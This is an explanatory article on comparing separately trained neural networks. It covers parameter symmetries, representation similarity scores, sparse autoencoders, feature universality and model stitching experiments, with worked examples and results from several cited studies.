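# Model stitching, relative representations and feature universality across neural networks

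## Why two networks trained on the same task have different internal coordinates

Two neural networks can do the same task equally well but store information in different internal coordinates, so a tool built to read one gives nonsense on the other. Model stitching, relative representations and feature matching are methods for comparing separately trained networks despite this difference. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small connecting map. Relative representations describe an input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Feature matching looks for the same learned feature in two networks.

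A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A layer with 512 units turns every input, such as a photograph, into 512 numbers, which form a point in a 512-dimensional space. That space is the layer's latent space, and the function that sends each input to its point is the representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, records a representation as a matrix R with one row for each input and one column for each neuron.

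Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures the network's error. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices of the run. A second run with the same data and a new seed usually produces a network that scores about as well but has quite different weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes such networks as far apart in the space of weights although they express similar functions. If unit 17 of the first network responds to dog ears, unit 17 of the second might respond to grass, or to no feature a person could name.

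### Changes that cancel out

Two networks trained on the same task can have different internal coordinates partly because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing the function it computes. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ applies the same nonlinear function to each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ reorders the hidden units, and replacing W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the outgoing weights to match. The new network computes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Permuting the units before applying σ gives the same result as permuting them afterward, so this equals W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which is the original W₂σ(W₁x) because PᵀP is the identity. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) uses this as its first example of a parameter symmetry,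 a change of weights that leaves the function the same for every input. A hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and for 512 units the number of orderings has more than 1,100 digits. The training objective has the same value for all of them.

Other symmetries depend on the nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the common ones. With ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Many more changes are possible if there is no nonlinearity between two layers, because W₂W₁ equals (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) for any invertible matrix g. The matrix g can rotate, stretch or shear the first layer's output, and g⁻¹ undoes the change in the second layer.

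A later layer can always undo an invertible matrix applied to the activations, but the earlier layer may not be able to produce the transformed activations. ReLU activations are never negative, and a 45-degree rotation would generally make some of them negative, so no ReLU layer could output the rotated version. Activations can therefore be rotated freely only where no unit-by-unit nonlinearity prevents it.

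In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, each block reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Blocks interact with it only through matrices and a normalisation step. In many models that step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size. Rotating a vector does not change its size, so one can rotate the whole stream, counter-rotate every matrix that reads from it, rotate every matrix that writes to it, and get the same output. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, depends on this invariance. Attention, which moves information between words, allows an even wider range of coordinate changes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention scores depend only on the product of two matrices, the query and key projections,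 so any invertible matrix can be inserted between them along with its inverse without changing the scores.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so a general rotation preserves the network's function only after those gains are folded into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, only reorderings and sign flips remain possible. Coordinate 17 of one model can then be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. An intervention that increases coordinate 17 in the first model would have to decrease coordinate 203 in the second to have the same effect.

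For some small architectures, these symmetries account for every way in which two networks can compute the same function but differ internally. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under stated conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can differ in ways these symmetries don't cover. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) computes the constant zero both when a = b = 0 and when a = 0 and b = −1, and no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

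In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer and more units than the function needs. Features in these networks can be added, duplicated or rescaled without changing the output. For example, adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero only moves each input's point in latent space. Using small networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), the researchers construct pairs that compute exactly the same function but whose tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. No rotation could align such a pair, because rotations leave these tables unchanged. Theiss and colleagues also find networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables.

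That result shows that the algebra allows equally good networks to vary enormously in their internal geometry. Theiss and colleagues also prove that choosing the weights of smallest total size can, under certain conditions, remove the ambiguity and leave a unique geometry. Only experiments can show how much variety ordinary training produces.

### The same up to which transformation?

Since unit numbers are arbitrary, asking whether two representations are "the same" has no answer until one says which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues make this precise. Choose a group of transformations, and call R and R′ equivalent if some member of the group turns R into R′. The choices that matter here run from strict to loose:

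| Ignore differences due to | What still has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | every activation of every unit |
| a permutation | each unit's activations, whatever its number |
| a rotation or reflection (orthogonal map) | distances and angles between inputs |
| an invertible affine map (a matrix, then a constant vector) | whatever a linear readout can extract |
| any invertible map, bends included | only which inputs the layer keeps apart |

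Each row includes the one above it. Unit-by-unit rescaling, the ReLU symmetry, has no separate row. It distorts angles, so it is not a rotation, but it is an affine map.

A looser standard makes agreement easier to find but less informative. The loosest standard in the table tests almost nothing, because any two layers that give distinct activations to distinct test inputs can be matched point by point, however differently they arrange those inputs. Most work therefore allows nothing looser than affine maps, and even these can be too permissive. One argument for allowing them, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues, is that a following linear layer could undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, every full-rank representation (roughly, one with no redundant rows) becomes equivalent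 to every other. They added that such maps can change how training proceeds, and preferred rotations as the standard.

### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extreme pictures of what training might do. In the "snowflakes" picture, networks with different initial weights, architectures or objectives have incompatible internals, even if they perform equally well. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's opening line that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Every good vision model would contain curve detectors, for instance, and a better model would contain better ones.

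The Anna Karenina picture makes two predictions that the snowflakes picture gives no reason to expect. First, the early layers of one good network should plug into another without much loss, even if the two were trained differently. Second, early layers from a stronger network, one that is wider or was trained on more data or for longer, should improve a weaker one.

Whether two networks count as alike depends on which transformations between their representations are allowed. If their representations must be identical, no two networks are alike. Bansal and colleagues note that plugging part of one network into another fails even when the two differ only by a permutation of their neurons. Allowing any invertible map would make almost every pair count as alike. The claims worth arguing about use a standard between these extremes, which is why Bansal and colleagues connect the two halves with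 a simple trainable layer that is too weak to learn the task by itself.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations. They first looked for a strict match between individual neurons. According to Klabunde and colleagues, they recorded each neuron's activation across inputs, correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, and paired those that correlated most strongly. A relaxed version let one neuron correspond to several. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, who were studying individual neurons in image classifiers, conjectured that similar features form across different models, an idea they called "universality".

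### Scores for whole layers

Instead of pairing neurons, one can give two whole layers a single similarity score. Three scores recur in this literature:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly with each other, then further such pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.
- Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two sets of activations after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other, in symbols the minimum of ‖RQ − R′‖ over orthogonal matrices Q.
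- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, after centring, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each similarity score ignores the transformations in one row of the table. CCA ignores any invertible affine map. Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections. CKA in its usual linear form ignores those and also uniform changes of scale. The choice of score matters even in small examples. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second network has the same two neurons with the first one multiplied by ten. CCA gives a perfect 1, since rescaling a neuron does not affect correlations, while linear CKA gives about 0.71. Both values are correct, so a reader needs to know which score was used to interpret a reported similarity.

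Ignoring rotations may also be wrong in some cases. Bansal and colleagues give the example of randomly shuffling the pixel positions of an image-like representation. The shuffle is an orthogonal map, so it leaves the CKA score unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout that the later layers of an image network rely on.

### From neurons to features

Whole-layer scores do not show which information two layers share. Neuron matching compares single neurons, which are often poor units of comparison because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its latent space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at once.

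Three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, illustrate superposition. If only the first feature is active, the activation vector has a dot product of 1 with that feature's vector and −0.5 with each of the other two. Setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If two features are equally active, both still have positive dot products, but at half strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore useful only when activity is sparse. It also means that the features do not line up with the coordinate axes, so inspecting neurons one at a time mixes the features up.

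A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to unmix them. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of the network under study, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the standard form. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), a list with one non-negative number for each dictionary entry. The decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature writes, and the matching number in z is how active that feature is on the present input. Training minimises the loss

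‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (sparsity penalty),

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The sparsity rule takes several forms. The original version uses ReLU and penalises the sum of the entries in z. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero below it. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues use a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the seventh layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The reconstruction captures about 89% of the variance of the activations. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

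Features have a large advantage over neurons for comparing networks because they can match even when the neurons do not. If the second latent space is a rotated copy of the first, rotating every dictionary direction with it leaves each feature active on exactly the same inputs, with the same loss. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a network with a hidden layer. Its features come in arbitrary order and it has its own random seed, so two dictionaries may differ even when they describe the same network.

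### How much agreement counts as universality

Claims of "universality" vary widely in strength. Strong universality is the claim that good networks learn the same individual features. Two image classifiers would satisfy it if their features matched one to one, so that each had one feature for curves bending left, one for dog fur and so on. A label written for a feature of the first model would then also apply to the matching feature in the second.

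Weak universality is only the claim that many features recur across networks, or that the networks' latent spaces agree up to a simple map. For example, seven out of ten features in one network might have close counterparts in the other, while three have none. Or an affine map might convert one network's activations into the other's latent space with little loss, whether or not individual features match. Such a map would be enough to transfer a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations), but it would not guarantee that the label for any particular feature still applies.

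Two dictionaries agree at the subspace level when they cover the same region of activation space but divide it into different features. For example, one dictionary might have arrows pointing north and east, and the other might have arrows pointing north-east and south-east. No arrow has a close partner, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 in generic directions and 20 confined to a shared two-dimensional plane. They generated activations by adding up eight features at a time and trained SAEs on them from several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features in nearly every run. A direction learned for the crowded plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run, although the plane itself was partly recoverable across seeds. So failing to match features one by one does not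 show that two dictionaries have found different things. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the toy model demonstrates a sufficient cause of such mismatches, but does not prove that every unmatched feature in a real language model arises this way.

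## Stitching layers: connecting half of one network to half of another

Stitching directly tests the Anna Karenina picture. If the network that supplies the early layers (the source) and the network that supplies the late ones (the receiver) differ mainly in their coordinates, a small map that only changes coordinates should be enough to make the combination work. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to find out whether the differences between separately trained image networks were real or only apparent.

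### The procedure

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Choose a layer in each network and cut there. Keep the source up to its cut and the receiver from its cut onward.
3. Insert a simple map T, the stitching layer, which carries the source's activations into the receiver's latent space.
4. Fit T on training inputs.
5. Run the stitched network on test inputs and compare its loss with that of the intact receiver.

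Write s(x) for the source's activations at its cut, r(x) for the receiver's own activations at its cut, and u for the receiver's remaining layers. The intact receiver computes u(r(x)), and the stitched network computes u(T(s(x))). Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over T in 𝒮 of L(u∘T∘s) − L(u∘r),

where L is the loss, 𝒮 is the family of maps the experimenter allows, and ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. Suppose the loss is the share of test images that a network gets wrong. If the receiver alone gets 5% wrong and the stitched network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that the source's early layers serve the receiver better than its own. Some researchers report relative accuracy instead, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

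Training rarely finds the best possible T, so the measured penalty is an upper bound on the penalty with the best T. A low penalty shows that a good map exists, but a high one may only mean that training failed to find one.

The map has to be weak because a strong one could learn the task by itself. If T could be any function, it could reproduce the receiver's missing layers from raw pixels, with zero penalty. Any source that gave different inputs different activations would then stitch equally well. An affine map can mix, rescale and shift the source's activations, but it cannot compute new nonlinear functions of them. Bansal and colleagues also choose maps that fold into a neighbouring layer, so that stitching two networks of the same design produces a network of that design.

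The family 𝒮 also fixes which differences between the networks the test ignores, such as permutations, rotations or any affine change.

### The map in a convolutional network and in a transformer

A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, keeps its activations in a grid. A layer might have 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 64 numbers at each of 1,024 positions in the image. The usual stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the 64 numbers at every position. It has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, for a total of 4,160 parameters. An unrestricted affine map on the whole layer would need more than four billion. The 1×1 convolution also cannot move information between positions, so the two networks must already represent each part of the image at the same place in the grid.

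If the two grids differ in size, the source's grid is resized first. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) uses bilinear interpolation, the usual method for resizing a picture. Bansal and colleagues add a normalisation step before and after the convolution to make training easier. They also tried convolutions covering up to 9 × 9 positions and found that the size hardly affected the stitched network's error.

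A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and keeps one vector for each. The stitch applies the same affine map to every token's vector. Bansal and colleagues stitched image transformers with 768 numbers per token, so the map is a 768 × 768 matrix. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps between the residual streams of language models.

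### Two ways to fit the map

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways of choosing T. Task loss matching trains T so that the stitched network does well on the task:

minimise over T the average of ℓ(u(T(s(x))), y),

where y is the correct answer for input x and ℓ measures the error. The error signal passes backward through the frozen layers u and changes only T. One can also use the receiver's own outputs in place of the correct answers, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and got much the same results.

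Direct matching ignores the task and makes the output of T resemble the receiver's own activations:

minimise over T the average of ‖T(s(x)) − r(x)‖².

Fitting the map to match the receiver's activations needs no labels and doesn't use the receiver's later layers until the final test. For linear maps, it is ordinary least squares. If the rows of matrix A are the source's activations and the rows of B are the receiver's, the best matrix is M = A†B, where A† is the pseudoinverse of A, which replaces the inverse when A is not square. In a convolutional network, every grid position in each image supplies a row, so 100 images on a 32 × 32 grid give 102,400 rows. Balogh and Jelasity computed their maps from just 100 images.

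A small example shows how the two methods can give different results. The source's layer has two units, and we look at one unit of the receiver. The table gives the activations of all three units on three inputs, followed by the outputs of two candidate maps.

| Input | Source's two units | Receiver's unit | Map with weights 3 and 1 | Map with weights 2 and 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
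| second | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| third | 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Direct matching looks for weights m₁ and m₂ that minimise

(m₁ − 2)² + m₂² + (m₁ + m₂ − 5)².

The example leaves out the constant term because, with only three inputs, a constant would make a perfect fit possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2m₁ + m₂ = 7 and m₁ + 2m₂ = 5, so m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 1. This map misses each target by 1, for a total squared error of 3, which is the lowest any choice of weights can achieve.

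Suppose the receiver's later layers output "dog" whenever this unit exceeds 0.5. The intact receiver then outputs "dog", "not dog" and "dog" for the three inputs. With the least-squares map, the unit takes the values 3, 1 and 4, so the stitched network outputs "dog" every time and is wrong on the second input. The map with weights 2 and 0 has three times the squared error, because it is far off on the third input, but it gives the right output on all three. The least-squares map is therefore better under direct matching, and the other map is better under task loss matching.

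Csiszárik and colleagues observed this trade-off in real networks. When they started task loss training from the least-squares solution, the stitched network improved at the task while its activations moved further from the receiver's own. The least-squares solution does not depend on where the receiver's decision boundaries lie.

### Plugging in, fine-tuning and probing

Three simpler experiments resemble stitching. The first is to connect the source to the receiver without a map, which fails because the two networks' units do not correspond. When Lenc and Vedaldi tried it, the hybrid network got more than 99% of images wrong.

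At the other extreme, full fine-tuning retrains the receiver's later layers on top of the source. The retrained layers can then compensate for almost any flaw in the source. Bansal and colleagues froze a network's early layers at random, untrained weights, retrained the layers above them, and found that the result could fail to distinguish this network from a trained one.

A linear probe has no receiver. Its accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the source's activations predicts the answer. Early layers score poorly even in excellent networks, because the later layers have not yet processed their output. Bansal and colleagues point out that an early layer of a better network will generally score below a late layer of a worse one. Stitching avoids this problem by passing the source's activations through the receiver's remaining layers. It also tests whether one network can use what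 another has computed, which a probe cannot do.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early convolutional network for classifying photographs, as the receiver. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, and on its own it got 43% of test images wrong. As sources they used three networks of similar but not identical structure, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of labelled scenes) and one on both. They fitted the stitches by task loss matching on ImageNet images and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs". The table gives each hybrid's error by how many of the source's five convolutional layers it contains.

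| Layers from the source | ImageNet source | Source trained on both | Places source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Replacing the first layer with one from either network doesn't reduce accuracy. The loss in accuracy grows with depth, reaching 7 percentage points for the ImageNet source and 22 for the Places source. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic codes for images and that the fifth is more specialised. The Places figure probably combines two effects, though. A network trained on scenes may encode objects in different coordinates, and it may also have discarded object details that scene recognition doesn't require, which no stitch can recover.

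Lenc and Vedaldi also found a conflict between the two ways of fitting in a related experiment, where they fitted maps inside AlexNet to compensate for turning the image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the task gave far fewer classification errors, although maps fitted to the activations reproduced the activations more closely.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

The ImageNet source differed from AlexNet in both structure and random initial weights. Csiszárik and colleagues isolated the effect of the initial weights by training pairs of convolutional networks that had the same architecture but started from different weights. They then stitched each pair at corresponding layers with a single affine map. Two of their architectures, the plain ten-layer Tiny-10 and the deeper ResNet-20, classified CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. The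 third, Inception V1, labelled attributes of celebrities' faces.

With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers. Stitching worked worst just after the first convolutional layer, where the hybrid still kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks stitched better. Changing the optimiser or removing batch normalisation never prevented stitching.

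Direct matching was much less reliable. It worked at nearly every layer of Tiny-10 and at many layers of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several others. The least-squares fit was more useful as a starting point for training on the task loss, which did consistently well from there but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution when it started from random values.

If the two networks had learned the same neurons in a different order, each row of the fitted matrix would need only one non-zero entry. Csiszárik and colleagues pushed the matrices toward this form by penalising non-zero entries. Direct matching broke down when 80 to 90% of the entries were zero. Task loss matching held up better, but they still concluded that the relation between two networks is not, in general, a pairing of neurons. At least for neurons, these networks therefore support weak universality of the affine kind rather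 than strong, one-to-one universality.

### Longer training, more data, other objectives

Bansal and colleagues, working independently at the same time, tested a wider range of differences between networks. Their first experiment again compared networks that differed only in random seed. They trained two copies of each architecture on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 at three widths, the much deeper ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. They then stitched each pair at a series of layers. Stitching raised error by at most about 3 percentage points. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

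Replacing the receiver's first layer with the source's, then its first two, then its first three, and so on, produces a chain of networks from the receiver to the source. If every network in the chain performs well, Bansal and colleagues call the pair "stitching-connected". They conjecture that, for natural architectures and data, almost any two networks produced by the same training procedure are stitching-connected. Training could in principle have produced networks with incompatible internals, as in the snowflakes picture, but in these experiments it did not.

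The second experiment stitched together networks trained with different objectives. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images instead of labelled ones, for example by learning to give similar activations to two crops of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained by three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO), each with a simple classifier on top, and stitched them into a supervised network of the same ResNet-50 architecture. The penalty stayed within about 5 percentage points at every layer they tested. Labels were not used to train the source's early layers, so the compatibility cannot come from both networks having seen the same labels.

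Poor labels also reduced performance surprisingly little. One source had learned only to tell animals from objects, and others had learned from CIFAR-10 with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced by random ones. The first half of each source's layers worked about as well in a normal receiver as the receiver's own. Only a source trained on entirely random labels did worse.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. The penalty was high at later layers, as it should be if the stitch isn't learning the task, but low at the first few. A random first layer evidently preserves enough of the image for an affine map and the rest of the receiver to recover. A low penalty between two trained networks at their first layers is therefore hardly evidence that training gave them anything in common. Support for the Anna Karenina picture comes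 from the low penalties between trained networks at the middle and late layers.

If that picture is right, layers from a better network should also improve a weaker one, and they did. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and stitched each into the network trained on 10,000. Early layers from the 25,000-image network lowered the receiving network's error. Longer training and greater width had a similar effect, though layers from a narrow network did not help a wide one. A network trained on more data might instead have learned a different kind of feature that the weaker network's later layers could not use.

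The amount of data mattered most in the middle layers and hardly at all in the first few. Bansal and colleagues used this to reduce the amount of training. They trained about half of a network's layers, those near the two ends, on only 5,000 images, then froze them and trained the rest on the full set. The final accuracy was within 2 or 3 percentage points of a normally trained network's.

### Why not simply use CKA?

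Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes less computation than stitching because it needs no training, but in these experiments the two methods often led to different conclusions. For a self-supervised and a supervised network on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. For networks trained on 5,000 and on 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0 at some layers, although stitching the better network's layers into the weaker one improved it.

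Bansal and colleagues attribute such disagreements to CKA counting every difference in the activations, whether or not the network uses it. For example, if we add 1,000 units of random noise to a layer of 512 uncorrelated units, and all 1,512 have the same variance, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is about 0.58. A stitch can give the noise units a weight of zero and lose nothing. CKA is also symmetric, so it can show that two layers differ but not that one is better. Finally, it is unclear what the difference between CKA scores of 0.9 and 0.8 means, while a stitching penalty of 3 percentage points has an obvious practical meaning.

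Csiszárik and colleagues showed how far CKA and stitching accuracy can diverge. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA dropped below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. For comparison, stitched pairs of different ResNet-20 networks had an average CKA of about 0.92.

Stitching also has drawbacks. Its results depend on the chosen task, and Klabunde and colleagues note that the randomness of training the stitch makes them less stable. The weakest part of the case against CKA is Bansal and colleagues' argument that stitching results match the intuition that good networks learn similar things, because the experiments are supposed to test that intuition. Balogh and Jelasity go further and argue that task loss matching can make very different layers look alike.

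### Larger models and more distant layers

The networks in these experiments were small by today's standards, and source and receiver usually had the same architecture and were stitched at corresponding depths. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched large general-purpose vision models that differ in training data and objective. One pair was DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both have 24 layers, and the task was to classify satellite images. The stitch was a small two-layer network with a ReLU, which is more expressive than an affine map.

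Both standard ways of fitting a stitch had problems in the receiver's early layers. When Mai and colleagues put DINOv2 before SigLIP2 at layer 2 and trained the stitch on the task from a random start, accuracy was only 25.1%, compared with 46.7% and 53.5% for linear probes on the two intact models. They suspect that the training signal deteriorates as it passes back through so many frozen layers. With direct matching, the problem is that small mismatches at the stitch can grow as they pass through later layers.

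To fix this, they first fitted the stitch so that the receiver's final activations matched its normal ones, instead of matching activations at the cut, and then trained on the task. At layer 2, this raised accuracy from 25.1% to 51.7% with the same two models and the same kind of stitch, so the earlier low accuracy was due to a bad fit, not incompatible models.

At deeper layers, the stitched model outperformed the probes on both DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the two models it was built from. The stitch had learned from the satellite images, so Mai and colleagues checked whether it alone explained the gain by inserting an identical stitch into each original model separately. The stitched models still outperformed both of these controls, which suggests that they combine information from DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

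In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) connected very low layers of image classifiers to very high ones, and also stitched across architectures. One hybrid joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and its accuracy on ImageNet was close to that of the original models. To achieve this, Traft resized the grid of activations, replaced the affine map with more complex nonlinear ones, and passed the activations through a narrow middle layer to save computation. A nonlinear stitch can do some of the processing that the skipped layers would have done, so his results are better evidence that parts of different networks can work together than that distant layers represent the same things.

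## Does a successful stitch show that two networks represent the same things?

The inference from a low stitching penalty to similar representations has four steps:

1. The stitched network does the task about as well as the intact receiver.
2. The stitch is too weak to do the task by itself.
3. Therefore the receiver's later layers are getting roughly the activations they normally get.
4. Therefore the source and the receiver represent the same things.

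Bansal and colleagues showed that many pairs of networks stitch with little loss, and their control with an untrained source suggests that a stitch at later layers can't do the whole task by itself. But a receiver might give the right answers from activations unlike its own. Two networks might also produce interchangeable activations from different properties of the input, for example if one identified fire engines by colour and the other by shape.

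### Late layers stitched into early ones

If good accuracy meant the receiver was getting its normal activations, a layer should stitch well into its counterpart and badly into layers that do a different job. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this with sixteen small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers, all more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the source into every block of the receiver and trained the stitch on the task.

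They found that each source layer stitched well into every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. A layer two-thirds of the way through the source, for instance, would work anywhere in the first two-thirds of the receiver. Stitching from an early layer to a much later one did not work. Pairing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34 gave the same pattern. They had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbour or two.

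As a control, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with untrained networks. Accuracy stayed low except in some cases where the stitched network contained only a few untrained layers. The accuracy with trained networks therefore did not come from the stitch alone.

They saw two possible explanations. One is that distant layers share the information that matters. If a network gradually discards everything except the image's class, a stitch from a late layer only has to pass on the class. The other, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch produces activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer.

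To test the hacking hypothesis, they measured how far the stitch's output was from the receiver's own activations, using a directly matched stitch as a baseline. They predicted that the task-trained stitch's output would be many orders of magnitude further away than the baseline's. It was usually further away, but by less than predicted, and they concluded that the result did not settle the question. They also stitched later layers into the very first layer, so that the stitch's output was an image. These images lost detail as the source layer got deeper but showed no other clear pattern.

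### Activations the receiver never normally gets

Balogh and Jelasity found better evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks (small image transformers) on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights. They then stitched together layers of the same network. Connecting layer 3 to layer 6 skips some layers, and connecting layer 6 to layer 3 repeats some. Connecting a layer to itself requires no change, so each layer should be most similar to itself under any reasonable measure. They also compared different networks, where the most similar layer should be the one in the same position.

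The table shows how often each measure identified the right layer. One can score direct matching by the stitched network's accuracy or by the remaining error between the mapped activations and the receiver's own.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
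| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

With eight blocks in ResNet-18 and twelve in ViT-Ti, random guessing would score 12.5% and 8.3%. None of the measures reliably found the corresponding layer in a different transformer, so that column provides little evidence about task loss matching in particular. The failures within a single network are much stronger evidence against it, because Balogh and Jelasity started every stitch from the direct matching solution, which for a layer stitched to itself is the identity map. Training on the task then moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

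Some of the wrong picks were probably near-ties, because many distant layers stitched with almost the receiver's full accuracy, leaving small differences to decide which layer came first. But if a similarity measure scores a layer about as high with a distant layer as with itself, it fails to distinguish between the two.

To find out what the receiver was getting, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer. The detector is a network that classifies the layer's normal activations and also assigns each one an energy,

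energy = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zⱼ is the detector's output for class j. A confident output gives a low energy. With ten classes, one output of 10 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −10, while ten outputs of 0 give about −2.3. Further training pushed the energy down for the layer's activations on CIFAR-like images and up for its activations on 300,000 unrelated images. A high energy therefore marks an activation as unlike those the layer normally produces.

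They then measured how well the energy separated stitched activations from the receiver's own. A score of 0.5 means the energy does not distinguish them, and a score of 1 means it separates them completely. With task loss matching, separation was complete for most pairs of layers, even though most of the stitched networks were highly accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some layers produced abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves. With direct matching, the stitched activations looked abnormal only when accuracy was low.

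Resizing the grid of activations could have caused the abnormality in the ResNets, so Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout. Task loss matching still gave high accuracy but abnormal activations.

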